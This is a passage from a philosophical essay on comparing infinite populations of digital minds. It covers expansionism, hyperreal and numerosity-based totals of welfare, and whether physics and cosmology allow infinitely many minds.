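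The reply succeeds against the charge that expansionism favours some people over others, but it is less convincing about relocation. Wilkinson himself finds it "a little strange" to measure a group of people by density, because the group's size could change when its members move. He prefers to measure sets of positions, which can't move. But the people benefit, not the positions, and there are just as many people after the swap.

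### The conflict with Permutation Invariance

Suppose a mind runs permanently at each site. In one world, the minds at every third site are at level 1 and the rest are at 0. In another, the levels are reversed. Expansionism ranks the second world higher because two-thirds of its minds are at level 1. But both groups of minds are countably infinite, so some permutation swaps them, and applying it to both worlds turns each into the other. If Permutation Invariance held, the first world would then also have to rank above the second, which contradicts the original ranking. Expansionism therefore violates Permutation Invariance for minds.

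Wilkinson assumes a related principle, that a ranking stays the same if we change who people are in the same way in both worlds and leave everything else alone. If two minds trade sites and each takes on the other's welfare level, the pattern of welfare along the line stays the same, and so does his ranking. The rearrangement above, by contrast, changes which *positions* have which level. Goodman and Lederman assumed that the population has no natural order, so they had no reason to distinguish the two cases.

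The dispute is therefore about whether the distances between minds matter, or only the minds and their welfare. A rearrangement that changes the distances can legitimately change the ranking only if distances matter. Permutation Invariance doesn't settle this by itself, because applying it to minds alone already assumes that position is irrelevant.

### When every life is good but every moment is bad

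James Cain objected to Vallentyne's form of overtaking with cases in which comparing times and comparing people give opposite results. Jonsson's version, *Ordeal*, is the earlier example in which each person has a bad period followed by a good one that outweighs it.

| Person | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | … | Whole life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 4 | | | | | 2 |
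| 2 | | −8 | 16 | | | | 8 |
| 3 | | | −32 | 64 | | | 32 |
| 4 | | | | −128 | 256 | | 128 |
| 5 | | | | | −512 | … | 512 |
| Total in period | −2 | −4 | −16 | −64 | −256 | … | |

A rule that adds up welfare by time ranks Ordeal below a world where everyone is always at zero, even though every life in Ordeal is well worth living. Jonsson considers this a decisive objection to treating times as the basic locations. His own "people at times" avoid the problem because he assigns each person's whole life to their birth period.

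The levels don't have to grow. In Cain's *Infinite Utility* (1995), the population triples every month, and each person lives for eighty years and one month. Everyone has a headache in their first month of life and none afterwards. Each life contains 959 more good months than bad, but newcomers always outnumber everyone else by at least two to one, so most people have a headache at any given time. Overtaking ranks this population below one in which everyone has one good month followed by eighty years of pain. A rapidly growing population of digital minds could have the same structure if each mind had a brief unpleasant start.

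Someone who defends comparing populations time by time might say that our intuitions about infinity are unreliable. Cain (2005), in *Utilitarianism and the Moral Significance of an Individual*, responds with a case that has both an infinite and a finite version. Immortal people live along an endless street. A disease gives one of them a permanent headache in the first year, two more people in the second, four more in the third, and so on. We can either delay each headache by a year or make each one last only a year. In every calendar year, one fewer person is in pain if we delay the headaches than if we shorten them. But delaying saves each person only one year of pain, while shortening saves each person an eternity of it.

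In the finite version, a cure arrives when a single radioactive atom decays, probably after billions of years. If the decay takes k years, the delay prevents k more years of pain in total. Cain still prefers the shorter headaches, because the delay leaves some people in pain for almost the whole time. A total utilitarian could disagree and ask why the delay should be better for every finite k but worse if the disease never ends.

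In the finite version, the delay completely spares about half the people the disease would otherwise have reached, because the cure arrives before their headaches start. In the infinite version, no cure ever arrives, so the delay spares nobody. The finite cases therefore don't show that adding up by time gives the right result in the infinite one.

### Spheres of suffering and happiness

Cain's best-known case involves infinitely many immortal people spread through space. A sphere one foot wide appears and widens by a foot every year. In the Sphere of Suffering, everyone outside is happy and everyone inside suffers. In the Sphere of Happiness, it is the other way round.

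In the Sphere of Suffering, only finitely many people are inside the sphere at any time, so infinitely many are happy. But the sphere eventually reaches everyone, and no one ever leaves it, so each person is happy for a finite time at most and then suffers forever. Almost anyone would rather live in the Sphere of Happiness, where each person suffers for a finite time at most and is then happy forever.

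Expansionism gives a verdict only after we decide how to combine distance with time. Suppose an immortal mind runs at every site on the server line, and a fault spreads from site 0 by one site in each direction every year. Each mind's yearly level is 1 until the fault reaches it and −1 afterwards. In the other world, a repair spreads at the same speed, and each mind's yearly level is −1 until the repair reaches it and 1 afterwards.

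| How we combine distance and time | Share of a very large region that the fault or repair has reached | Better world |
|---|---|---|
| One year counts as ten sites | About 6% | Spreading fault |
| One site counts as ten years | About 94% | Spreading repair |

Wilkinson notes that space and time have different units and that we could combine them in many ways. He says the choice doesn't affect his own problem cases, but it determines the result in this one. We could rank outcomes only when every way of combining space and time gives the same ranking, but then we could not rank endless happiness for everyone above endless suffering for everyone.

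Relativity makes it even harder to use time, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which events are simultaneous. Cain imagines one endless series of events worth 1 each and another whose first event is worth −½ and the rest −1. For one observer, the two series happen in step, so the running total is ½ after every pair. For another, the bad series starts one event earlier and then stays in step, so the total is −½ after every pair. Under overtaking, the first observer would judge the act that causes both series to be good, and the second would judge it to be bad. Wilkinson's rule assumes a simpler geometry in which distances don't depend on the observer, and he discusses relativity separately in *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe*.

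Wilkinson doesn't deny that Cain's cases count against expansionism. He calls it an odd view at first and accepts that it may sometimes be better *not* to make some people better off, even when nobody would be worse off. He also has some sympathy with Askell's view that ethics is concerned with people, not with how welfare is spread across space and time. But he argues that the alternatives are worse because they leave too many realistic choices without an answer. Yet a missing answer seems easier to accept than a wrong one, and in Ordeal his rule ranks a world where nobody's life is worth anything above one where everyone's life is good.

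## Can a finer measure of infinite size replace cardinality?

Most of the rules so far compare infinite worlds by adding up the differences between them, because the totals are infinite or undefined. Another response is to keep the totals but use a different kind of number for them. In the full world, minds 1, 2, 3 and so on all live at level 1. By cardinality, this world has as many minds as the world without mind 1, because ℵ₀ + 1 = ℵ₀. In a number system where adding 1 always makes an infinite number larger, an extra good life would always raise the total. Mathematicians have built such systems, and the philosopher Toby Ord applies one of them to infinite worlds in *Evaluating the Infinite*.

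### Was Cantor's measure inevitable?

The idea that an infinite part can be smaller than an infinite whole dates back at least to the ninth-century mathematician Thabit ibn Qurra, according to *Measuring the Size of Infinite Collections of Natural Numbers* (Mancosu 2009). He held that the even numbers are half of all numbers and the multiples of three are a third, since any three consecutive numbers include exactly one multiple of three. Around 1220, Robert Grosseteste wrote that the collection of all numbers exceeds the collection of even numbers by the odd numbers. Bernard Bolzano knew that an infinite set can be paired one-to-one with a part of itself, but denied that this made the two equal in number.

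In the sixth century, Philoponus used a population to argue that no infinity can exceed another. If the world had no beginning, infinitely many people would have lived before Socrates, and everyone born since would make the number greater than infinity. He thought this was impossible, so he concluded that the world had a beginning.

None of these thinkers developed a full arithmetic of infinite sizes. Cantor did, and in 1947 Kurt Gödel argued that any such arithmetic would have to agree with Cantor's about which sets are equal. His argument goes roughly like this:

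1. The number of things in a collection doesn't change if we alter their properties or relations, such as their colours or positions, while keeping the same things.
2. If two collections of objects match one to one, we could in principle alter each object in the first until it was just like its partner in the second.
3. The first collection would then be indistinguishable from the second, so they would have the same number of members.
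4. By step 1, they had the same number all along.

Mancosu replies that step 1 already contains Cantor's answer. On a rival measure, the number of members can depend on how we group them, although grouping makes no difference in finite collections. In *Set Size and the Part-Whole Principle*, Parker calls Gödel's argument an "intuition pump" and points out that the part-whole principle is intuitive too. As Lanzet (2023) explains, the philosopher Whittle denies that cardinality even resembles our ordinary notion of size.

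Still, step 1 seems harder to reject for minds than for numbers. Unlike a number, a digital mind can move to another server, and it is hard to believe that moving minds changes how many there are.

Philip Kitcher defended Cantor's choice by arguing that Cantor's theory generalised ordinary arithmetic, while Bolzano couldn't compare sets with different members. Mancosu answers that newer theories can compare such sets and preserve more of ordinary arithmetic than Cantor's does. He accepts that Cantor's theory has been more fruitful in mathematics, but that doesn't make cardinality the right measure for comparing populations.

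### Numerosity

The best-developed alternative is *numerosity*, which Vieri Benci proposed in 1995 and developed with Mauro Di Nasso and Marco Forti. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Numerosities* explains it with a row of numbered containers. We put finitely many things in each container and keep a running count as we move along the row. If mind n goes in container n, the counts are:

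| Minds who exist | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | … |
| All except mind 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | … |
| Even-numbered | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | … |
| Odd-numbered | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | … |
| Square-numbered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | … |

For a finite population, the running count eventually stops at the number of minds. For an infinite one it never stops, so Benci and Di Nasso use the whole sequence of counts to define the size. Wenmackers gives four rules for these sizes:

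- A set with one member has size 1.
- If two sets share no members, the size of their union is the sum of their sizes.
- If one set's running count never exceeds another's, its size isn't greater.
- A proper part is always smaller than the whole.

Sets with the same numerosity can always be matched one to one, though not all sets that can be matched this way have the same numerosity. The early theory covered only countable sets, but *A Euclidean comparison theory for the size of sets* (2022) and *The Euclidean Universe* (2021) extend the part-whole principle to much larger collections.

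### Hyperreal numbers and large sets

To treat these sequences as sizes, we need to know when two of them represent the same number. The *hyperreal numbers*, which Abraham Robinson developed in the 1960s as a foundation for calculus, provide a way to do this. They include all the ordinary real numbers, along with infinitely large and infinitely small ones. We can build them in three steps:

1. Represent each number by an endless sequence of real numbers. The number 7 is (7, 7, 7, …), and (1, 2, 3, …) is an infinite number called ω.
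2. Add and multiply sequences position by position. So ω + 1 is (2, 3, 4, …) and 2ω is (2, 4, 6, …).
3. Decide which sets of positions are *large*. Two sequences represent the same number if they agree on a large set of positions. One number is greater than another if its entries are greater on a large set of positions.

A free ultrafilter is a choice of large sets that follows these rules:

- Any set that leaves out at most finitely many positions is large.
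- For every set of positions, either that set or the set of remaining positions is large, but not both.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
- The positions that two large sets have in common form a large set.

These rules let us compare any two hyperreals. We divide the positions into those where the first sequence is ahead, those where the second is ahead, and those where they are equal. If none of these three sets were large, all three of their complements would be, and so would the intersection of those complements. But that intersection is empty, and the empty set isn't large, so at least one of the three sets is large. Two of them can't both be large, because they have no positions in common.

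The number ω is greater than a million because every entry after the millionth is greater than a million. It is less than ω + 1, whose entries are larger at every position. By the *transfer principle*, every first-order statement that is true of the real numbers is also true of the hyperreals. It follows that ω − ω = 0, whereas ℵ₀ − ℵ₀ had no single answer.

### Adding up to ω

We can't just turn a world's list of welfare levels into a hyperreal. Bostrom points out that (1, 1, 1, 1, …) and (1, 3, 1, 1, …) would then be the same number, because they differ at only one position. Improving one life would still make no difference to the total.

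The solution is to use running totals. Ord suggested this to Bostrom in 2004, and Marcus Pivato studied it independently in a 2008 working paper. An ordinary infinite sum is the limit of its running totals, if there is one. Ord instead uses the whole sequence of running totals as the sum:

u₁ + u₂ + u₃ + … = (u₁, u₁ + u₂, u₁ + u₂ + u₃, …)

He describes this as adding up to position ω. If we count absent minds as 0, we get these totals:

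| World | Welfare levels | Running totals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full world | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 1, 2, 3, 4, … | ω |
| Everyone at level 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, … | 2, 4, 6, 8, … | 2ω |
| Mind 1 missing | 0, 1, 1, 1, … | 0, 1, 2, 3, … | ω − 1 |
| Only even-numbered minds | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 0, 1, 1, 2, … | ω/2, rounded down |
| Only square-numbered minds | 1, 0, 0, 1, … | 1, 1, 1, 2, … | √ω, rounded down |

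The last total is infinite but smaller than any fixed fraction of ω. For example, √n is less than a millionth of n once n exceeds a trillion, so √ω is less than ω/1,000,000. Ord calls numbers like this "lesser infinities". A world with only the square-numbered minds, each at level 1,000, is therefore worse than a world with only every millionth mind, each at level 1.

If one mind gains d units, every running total from that mind onwards rises by d, so the world's total also rises by d. The engineer's rescue therefore raises the total, and the method satisfies Strong Pareto. It also satisfies Finite Anonymity, because rearranging finitely many minds doesn't change the running totals after the last mind that moves.

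Assigning each world a number also helps when outcomes are uncertain. Bostrom compares a world worth ω + 2 with a gamble that gives ω with probability p and ω + 3 otherwise. The gamble's expected value is ω + 3(1 − p), so it is better if p is less than ⅓. We couldn't work this out from a ranking of the three worlds alone.

### Different ultrafilters give different answers

The rules for large sets don't determine whether the set of odd positions or the set of even positions is large. In the table of running counts, the odd-numbered minds outnumber the even-numbered minds by one at every odd position, and the counts are equal at every even position. So there is one more odd-numbered mind than there are even-numbered minds if the set of odd positions is large, and the two groups are equal if the set of even positions is large. Choosing between these is the same as deciding whether ω is odd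 or even. Mancosu notes that Descartes refused to bother with people who asked such questions about infinite numbers.

The choice of ultrafilter can change a set's size by infinitely many minds, not just one. Wenmackers describes a set made of increasingly long blocks of numbers: 3 to 4, then 17 to 256, then 65,537 to 4,294,967,296, and so on. Depending on the ultrafilter, the minds with these numbers could be a tiny share of the population (about √ω minds) or nearly all of it (about ω − √ω).

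The choice of ultrafilter can even determine whether a world is good or bad. In an example of Ord's, the welfare levels are 1, −2, 3, −4 and so on, so the running totals are 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, the total is ω/2 + ½ and the world is infinitely good. If it contains the set of even positions instead, the total is −ω/2 and the world is infinitely bad.

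We can't fix this by choosing the correct ultrafilter, because nobody can specify one. Benci and Di Nasso's theory also requires a *selective* ultrafilter, and the standard axioms of set theory, even with the axiom of choice, don't settle whether any exist.

Parker gives an example of how an arbitrary choice could mislead us. A lunch truck offers meal A for free and meal B, which is A with a side dish, for a dollar. Meal C also costs a dollar but can't be compared with either. If we arbitrarily rank C above A, we might pay a dollar for C with no reason to think it is better than the free meal.

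Wenmackers discusses a theory by Kateřina Trlifajová that avoids arbitrary choices by counting a set of positions as large only if it leaves out at most finitely many. The theory gives each set a unique size without an ultrafilter, but some sizes can't be compared with each other.

Ord keeps the ultrafilters but treats a claim as settled only if it is true on all of them. This leaves unsettled whether the world in his example is good or bad. But if one mind gains 7 units, the new world is better by exactly 7 on every ultrafilter.

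With this restriction, Ord finds that his ranking matches the one given by overtaking, which favours a world whose running total eventually moves ahead and stays there. If one world stays ahead after some position, it leads at all but finitely many positions, and every free ultrafilter counts that set as large. If it never stays ahead for good, there are infinitely many positions where it isn't ahead, and some free ultrafilter counts that set as large. Ord therefore says that overtaking is probably simpler if we only want to rank worlds. His method also measures how much better one world is than another. Fixing one ultrafilter would rank every pair of worlds, but earlier proofs show that nobody can describe such a complete ranking.

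### When a delay makes the world worse

Suppose each mind in the full world starts one period later but has the same life. If we add up welfare by period, the levels change from 1, 1, 1, … to 0, 1, 1, …, and the total falls from ω to ω − 1. If the levels are originally 1, 2, 3, …, the same delay lowers the total by ω.

Ord defends this result by pointing out that we can turn 1, 2, 3, 4, … into 0, 1, 2, 3, … either by delaying everything by one period or by taking one unit away from every period. The Pareto principle implies that the reduction makes things worse, and Ord thinks the situation has too little structure for us to treat the delay differently. This seems right if we know only how much welfare each period contains. But if we also know which minds live when, we can tell the two changes apart, because only the reduction makes anyone's life worse.

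Moving things has the same effect on numerosity. When every guest in Hilbert's hotel moves up one room, the numerosity of the occupied rooms falls from ω to ω − 1, although no guest has left.

Parker shows that any measure that follows the part-whole principle has this problem. Consider three groups of servers, at sites 0, 2, 4, …, at sites 1, 3, 5, … and at sites 2, 4, 6, …. The first group is the third plus a server at site 0, so it is larger by one. The second group's size can't fall between theirs, because groups can't differ by half a server. So if we can compare all three, the second group can't be the same size as both of the others. Yet the same move, shifting every server along one site, turns the first group into the second and the second into the third.

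This can happen in a small space too. Parker places points around a circle at angles of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, in radians. No two points coincide, because a full turn is 2π radians and π is irrational. Rotating the circle by one radian moves the points to 1, 2, 3 and so on, which is the original set without its first point. By the part-whole principle, the rotated set is smaller. Some tiny rotations change the set's size by more than a million points.

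Parker thinks these measures must either leave many simple sets unranked or make arbitrary and misleading distinctions, but he doesn't conclude that they are false.

For digital minds, the timing of experience could matter a great deal. The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that a finite supply of energy could support infinitely many years of conscious experience if each active period were followed by an exponentially longer hibernation. By year n, a mind would have been active for only about log n years. Ord therefore suggests that this future may be worth only about log ω, much less than the ω of constant flourishing. But a mind that didn't experience the hibernations could have the same experiences in both futures. If we added up welfare by years of experience instead of calendar years, both would be worth ω.

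### Choosing where to start

When minds are spread through space, Ord adds up the welfare in larger and larger regions around a chosen origin. The choice of origin can change the result completely. This happens when we put the infinite soccer team on the server line, so that the mind at each site k has welfare level k, and add up the welfare using one of Bostrom's methods. The method starts with one site and adds one more on each side at every step.

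| Starting site | Running totals | Total before the update | Total after everyone gains one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1, −3, −5, … | −2ω + 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0, … | 0 | 2ω − 1 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, … | 2ω − 1 | 4ω − 2 |

The update adds 2ω − 1 whichever site we start from, so we can safely say it makes the world better. But the same population can be infinitely bad, neutral or infinitely good depending on the starting site. Moving the starting site one place to the right changes the total by the same amount as giving every mind an extra unit of welfare.

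Ord accepts that physical space has no special origin and that relativity creates further problems. He also sees no clear reason to stop adding at ω rather than at ω/2, which also comes after every finite position. He considers treating ω as a conventional unit, like the metre.

Another problem arises when each period contains infinitely many minds. If every period is worth ω, it seems natural to value the whole future at ω × ω, or ω². A future with one mind per period, at levels 1, 3, 5 and so on, has running totals of 1, 4, 9 and so on, so it is also worth ω², even though it is worse in every period. Ord suggests expanding across space and time together, but leaves the problem open.

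### Surreal numbers

John Conway's *surreal numbers* form an even larger system that also contains finite, infinite and infinitely small numbers. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses them to evaluate choices with infinite payoffs. Adding something to an infinite surreal number always changes it, which removes the usual problems when there are finitely many possible states of the world. The paper doesn't address problems that arise only when there are infinitely many states.

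In *Counting Sets with Surnatural Numbers*, Lynch and Mackey (2023) use surreal numbers to measure sets in a way that follows the part-whole principle. *Numbers and numerosities* (2025) explores how surreals, hyperreals and numerosities are related. Ord thinks surreals might better justify choosing ω, which has a more special role among them. But a larger number system doesn't determine which number to assign to a world, a point Bostrom makes about hyperreals. Decision theory can take the values of outcomes as given, but someone who adds up welfare has to explain how the values of individual lives produce the value of a world.

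### Minds without an order

All of Ord's totals depend on an order or a place to start. He considers treating an infinite population simply as a set of people, each with their own welfare, but writes that he "can't see how to apply the hyperreal method" to it. If minds have no natural order, we must number them to calculate running totals, and the numbering affects the result. For example, we could renumber the full world so that the odd-numbered minds get the square numbers and the even-numbered minds get all the others. The total for the originally even-numbered minds would then rise from about ω/2 to about ω − √ω, although nothing about them had changed.

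We could try to avoid numbering the minds by using finite groups of them in place of positions. For each world, we would record the total welfare of every finite group. We would then choose an ultrafilter to specify which collections of groups are large, and require that the groups containing any given mind form a large collection.

Let ν be the full world's total under this method. Removing mind 1 lowers the total by one in every group that includes it, so the new total is ν − 1. Raising everyone to level 2 doubles the total in every group, giving 2ν. Neither result depends on the order of the minds or on which ultrafilter we choose.

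But the even-numbered minds no longer have to make up about half the population. We can enlarge any finite group by adding mostly even-numbered minds or mostly odd-numbered ones, so depending on the ultrafilter, the even-numbered minds can make up almost all of the population or almost none of it. The same problem arises when we compare two infinite populations with no members in common, so we can't use this method to say which is larger.

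If we again accept only what is true on every ultrafilter, one world is better than another when it has a higher total on some finite group and on every larger finite group that contains that group. This is almost the same as Vallentyne and Kagan's SBI1, but it doesn't require the lead to be at least some fixed amount. Choosing a single ultrafilter would let us rank every pair of worlds, but the ranking would violate Permutation Invariance, as every complete ranking that satisfies Strong Pareto does.

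We can say that the full world contains one more mind than the world missing mind 1 without putting the minds in any order. But saying that it contains twice as many minds as the world of even-numbered minds requires us to assume that their order matters.

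## Could the future contain infinitely many digital minds?

An infinite population could come about in at least four ways, each of which needs different physics.

| Route | What would be infinite | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| One program that never stops | The days of a single life | Endless time, and either unlimited energy or thoughts that keep getting cheaper |
| An endless succession of minds | The number of minds over time | The same, or a way into new parts of the universe |
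| Infinitely many minds at once | The number of minds at one time | Infinitely much hardware, already running |
| Other civilisations in an infinite universe | The number of minds elsewhere | Infinite space, with life arising throughout it |

A program that never stops is still one mind, so it provides an infinite collection only if we count its days instead of minds. It would also need more and more memory to keep having new thoughts, because with a fixed amount it has only finitely many possible states and must eventually return to an earlier one.

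Nobody starting from Earth could create infinitely many minds at once. Nothing travels faster than light, so after any finite time our machines will have reached only a finite region, which can store only a finite amount of information. Infinitely many minds could exist at once only if builders were already at work in infinitely many places.

### Is space infinite?

Other civilisations could make the population infinite without our help, provided that space is infinite. Cosmologists look for clues by measuring how space curves. A closed universe curves back on itself, like the surface of a ball, and has a finite volume. Flat and open universes are infinite in their simplest forms. But a flat universe can also be finite if it joins up with itself, like a video game in which a player who leaves the right side of the screen reappears on the left.

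Several recent results lean slightly towards an open universe. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) compared the distances of exploding stars with the history of the universe's expansion. They used three collections of stars, and the best fit for each was an open universe. A flat universe was about 2 sigma from the best fit, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in twenty. But when they left out the nearer stars, the best fit for one collection became a closed universe, and they don't consider the evidence conclusive.

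Data from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, give mixed evidence on whether space is curved. According to *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026), the DESI data fit a flat universe, but they favour an open one at about 2.4 sigma when combined with data on the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe. *Intertwined Constraints in Extended Cosmologies* (2026) notes that some analyses of this radiation alone had favoured a *closed* universe at more than 3 sigma. It finds no robust evidence of curvature in most measurements of the later universe. *The open-Universe signal* (2026) attributes the newer hint of an open universe to the model researchers used, not to real curvature.

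Measurement may never settle whether space is infinite. A large enough closed universe will look flat within any margin of error. We also see only a finite region, so even with clear evidence of open curvature, we could conclude that space is infinite only by assuming that the rest of it is similar.

### How much of the universe can we reach?

Even in an infinite universe, we might be able to reach only a finite amount of matter. The expansion of the universe is still speeding up, as Lea reported in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026), and cosmologists call the unknown cause dark energy. Krauss and Starkman calculate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that if dark energy stays constant, no signal we send today will ever reach anything more than about 18 billion light years away. Constant dark energy also fills space with faint background radiation, so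 nothing could cool below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero without using energy for refrigeration.

Dark energy may not be constant, though. In 2025, DESI's results combined with other data favoured changing dark energy at 4.2 sigma. Lahav and Shah (2026), in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, report that better supernova data have reduced this to between 3.2 and 3.4 sigma, below the 5 sigma physicists usually require to claim a discovery. They put the odds at about five to one in favour of the changing model. *SPT-3G D1* (2026) notes that two of the three supernova samples now give less than 3 sigma, while *Supernovae Unite* (2026) merges two large samples and still finds a preference for changing dark energy.

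Cosmologists remain divided over the DESI result. Catherine Heymans is very convinced by it, while George Efstathiou is confident that the DESI team has misinterpreted its data (Schilling, *Dark energy could be fading*, 2026). The final results of the Dark Energy Survey, another large project, also don't quite fit the standard theory (Quanta Magazine, *What Makes Up the Cosmos?*, 2026).

The answer matters a great deal for how many minds we could create.

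| If dark energy … | The universe … | Digital minds within our reach would have … |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | Expands faster and faster | Finite matter and a lowest temperature |
| Fades towards zero | Expands forever, but eventually slows down | No lowest temperature, though their energy may still run out |
| Becomes negative | Stops expanding and collapses | Limited time |
| Grows without limit | Tears itself apart, down to its atoms | Limited time |

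In the fading model that Lahav and Shah describe, matter again becomes the main influence on the expansion in about six billion years. Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, fit the data with a different model, in which dark energy probably becomes negative and the universe collapses when it is 33 billion years old, about 20 billion years from now. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) treats both fading and collapse as serious possibilities.

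Fading dark energy would remove the fixed horizon, but Krauss and Starkman argue that any civilisation could still collect only a finite amount of energy. Matter thins out as space expands, and in most universes even a very large machine's gravity would attract only a finite amount of it. The exception is a flat universe dominated by matter, where ever larger structures can keep forming. Our universe didn't seem to be like this when they wrote, but the fading model predicts roughly this kind of universe. They thought life would not last forever there either, because it would end up on isolated islands of matter or inside a giant black hole.

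### Endless thought on finite energy

A finite supply of energy could still support infinitely many thoughts if each thought used less energy than the one before. Dyson's hibernation proposal depends on this. He assumed that a mind at a lower temperature T could have the same experiences more slowly. Its speed would be proportional to T and its power use to T², so each moment of experience would use energy in proportion to T. *Universe creation on a computer* likewise points out that the minimum energy needed to process a bit of information falls with temperature.

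Cooling alone isn't enough, because a cold mind has trouble getting rid of heat. The most it can radiate is proportional to T³, which falls faster than the heat it produces. Dyson's solution was to spend only a fraction of the time awake, also proportional to T, and to keep radiating during sleep. If the temperature at time t is proportional to t⁻ᵖ, then:

- Total experience is proportional to ∫ t⁻²ᵖ dt, which is infinite if p ≤ ½.
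- Total energy use is proportional to ∫ t⁻³ᵖ dt, which is finite if p > ⅓.

Any p between these limits works. With p = ⅜, experience grows without limit, in proportion to t^¼, while power use falls quickly enough to keep total energy use finite. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as humanity could last forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Krauss and Starkman raise several objections. If dark energy is constant, the temperature cannot fall below a certain level, so each moment of experience requires at least a fixed amount of energy, and a finite supply allows only finitely many moments. If the temperature can keep falling, the sleeping minds still need an alarm clock, which uses power and will eventually break while nobody is awake to repair it.

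Memory is another problem, because a civilisation with finite matter has finite memory. It must eventually erase something to make room for new thoughts, and erasing information releases heat. A reversible computer avoids this heat by never erasing anything, but with finite memory it can only rearrange the same data. Krauss and Starkman don't consider this life. An ethicist might be less sure, since reliving the same good day could be good each time. But Krauss and Starkman's other objections, such as the eventual breakdown of any machine, apply to repeated experiences too.

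In *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001), Dyson concedes that digital life can't survive forever in a universe that keeps cooling. A digital system stores information in separate states with fixed energy gaps between them. Once the temperature is low enough, the system can't cross those gaps and stops working. He thinks analog life could avoid this, and gives the example of a cloud of dust grains that communicate through electric and magnetic forces. As the cloud cools, it expands, so the number of states available to each grain keeps growing.

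With this concession, both sides agree that a mind on an ordinary digital computer can't keep thinking forever. An endless succession of digital minds faces the same limit if each mind needs at least some fixed amount of computation. Even the dust cloud seems able to think forever only if dark energy fades, since otherwise it couldn't keep cooling.

The remaining possibilities are more speculative. Krauss and Starkman allow that we might create new "baby universes" or send information into them. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* considers a universe that keeps producing new regions. No civilisation would last forever, but each might send messages or representatives to later civilisations, which could do the same.

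The physicist Frank Tipler proposed that a collapsing universe could provide unlimited energy and infinitely many steps of computation before it ends. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that this requires a closed universe that will collapse. According to *Dark Energy and Life's Ultimate Future*, a civilisation would also have to colonise the whole universe and control how it collapses.

### Is there an upper limit on value?

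In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) argue that our decisions can affect only a finite amount of value. They assume that known physics is roughly right and that minds are physical. On these assumptions, the part of the universe we can influence has only finitely many possible arrangements, so a ranking of them from worst to best can have only finitely many steps.

They start with economic growth, which at 2% a year would make the economy 10⁸⁶⁰ times larger in 100,000 years. But a civilisation expanding at the speed of light can reach a volume that grows only with the cube of time, and any steady percentage growth eventually outpaces that. Their conclusion doesn't depend on resources running out soon, since people could keep finding better uses for the same matter for a very long time.

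Sandberg and Manheim argue that even if one good were infinitely better than another, large finite values would lead to the same choices. Suppose the world can hold at most nine units of each of three goods. If the goods are worth 1, 10 and 100 per unit, one unit of the best outweighs nine units of each of the others, which total 99. The formula in their paper values the best good at only 82, which is too low, but this is easy to fix and doesn't affect their argument.

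The argument that value is finite depends on the physics being right. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) says only that the possibilities in the part of the universe we can affect may be fundamentally finite.

### How many minds could a finite future hold?

A finite future could still be enormous. Published estimates depend mainly on how much matter or energy we could use and how much each life would need.

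| Source | Main assumptions | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Manheim | The Milky Way's entire mass becomes humans weighing 70 kg each | 4 × 10⁴⁰ people at once |
| Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) | 10¹³ stars each power 10⁴² operations a second, and a mind needs 10¹⁷ | 10³⁸ lives per century |
| Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) | Reachable stars power 10⁸⁵ operations in total, and a century of life needs 10²⁷ | 10⁵⁸ lives |

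Sandberg and Manheim calculate their figure for biological humans, ignoring their need for food and air. They also include dark matter, though nobody knows how to make people out of it. Ordinary matter is only 6.5% of the mass they use, enough for about 3 × 10³⁹ people. They say digital minds could take up far less space and live faster, but don't estimate how many there could be.

Waiting for the universe to cool could increase these numbers greatly. By my rough calculation, turning all of the Milky Way's ordinary matter into energy, and using it at the lowest temperature possible if dark energy stays constant, would provide enough energy to erase about 10¹¹¹ bits. If each operation erases one bit, that is enough for about 10⁸⁴ century-long lives, using Bostrom's figure for the number of operations each life requires. No real civilisation could be this efficient, and all these estimates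 depend on what counts as one digital mind.

### Dedekind's puzzle disappears in a finite future

A population of 10⁵⁸ minds can't be matched one to one with the same population minus mind 1. Dedekind's proof by induction shows that this is true of any finite population, however large.

The conflict between Anonymity and Strong Pareto disappears too. The remaining objections, such as a concern for average welfare or a wish to avoid the repugnant conclusion, don't depend on infinity.

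The puzzle disappears only if the number of minds is finite, and that doesn't depend only on how long the universe lasts. If Tipler were right, a universe could last for a finite time and still contain infinitely many thoughts. Our universe could also expand forever and contain only finitely many minds from our civilisation, if Krauss and Starkman are right.

### Are actual infinities impossible?

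Some people think we can rule out infinite populations without studying the universe. *A physicist's view of the universe* (2010) quotes William Stoeger's view that something unboundedly large can't physically exist because it has no definite quantity. Others point to Hilbert's hotel and say that a full hotel with room for more guests is absurd.

Set theory gives a good answer to both arguments. A countably infinite population has a definite size, ℵ₀. The hotel is strange, but contradictory only if we keep both the matching principle and the part-whole principle, and we can give up either. This removes the main reason for thinking that infinite populations can't exist, though it doesn't prove that they do.

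Physics doesn't rule out infinitely many digital minds either. *Constructibility of the universal wave function* (2015) points out that known laws don't imply a limit on every physical quantity. A limit on the size of space, for example, might require our theory of gravity to fail at very large distances.

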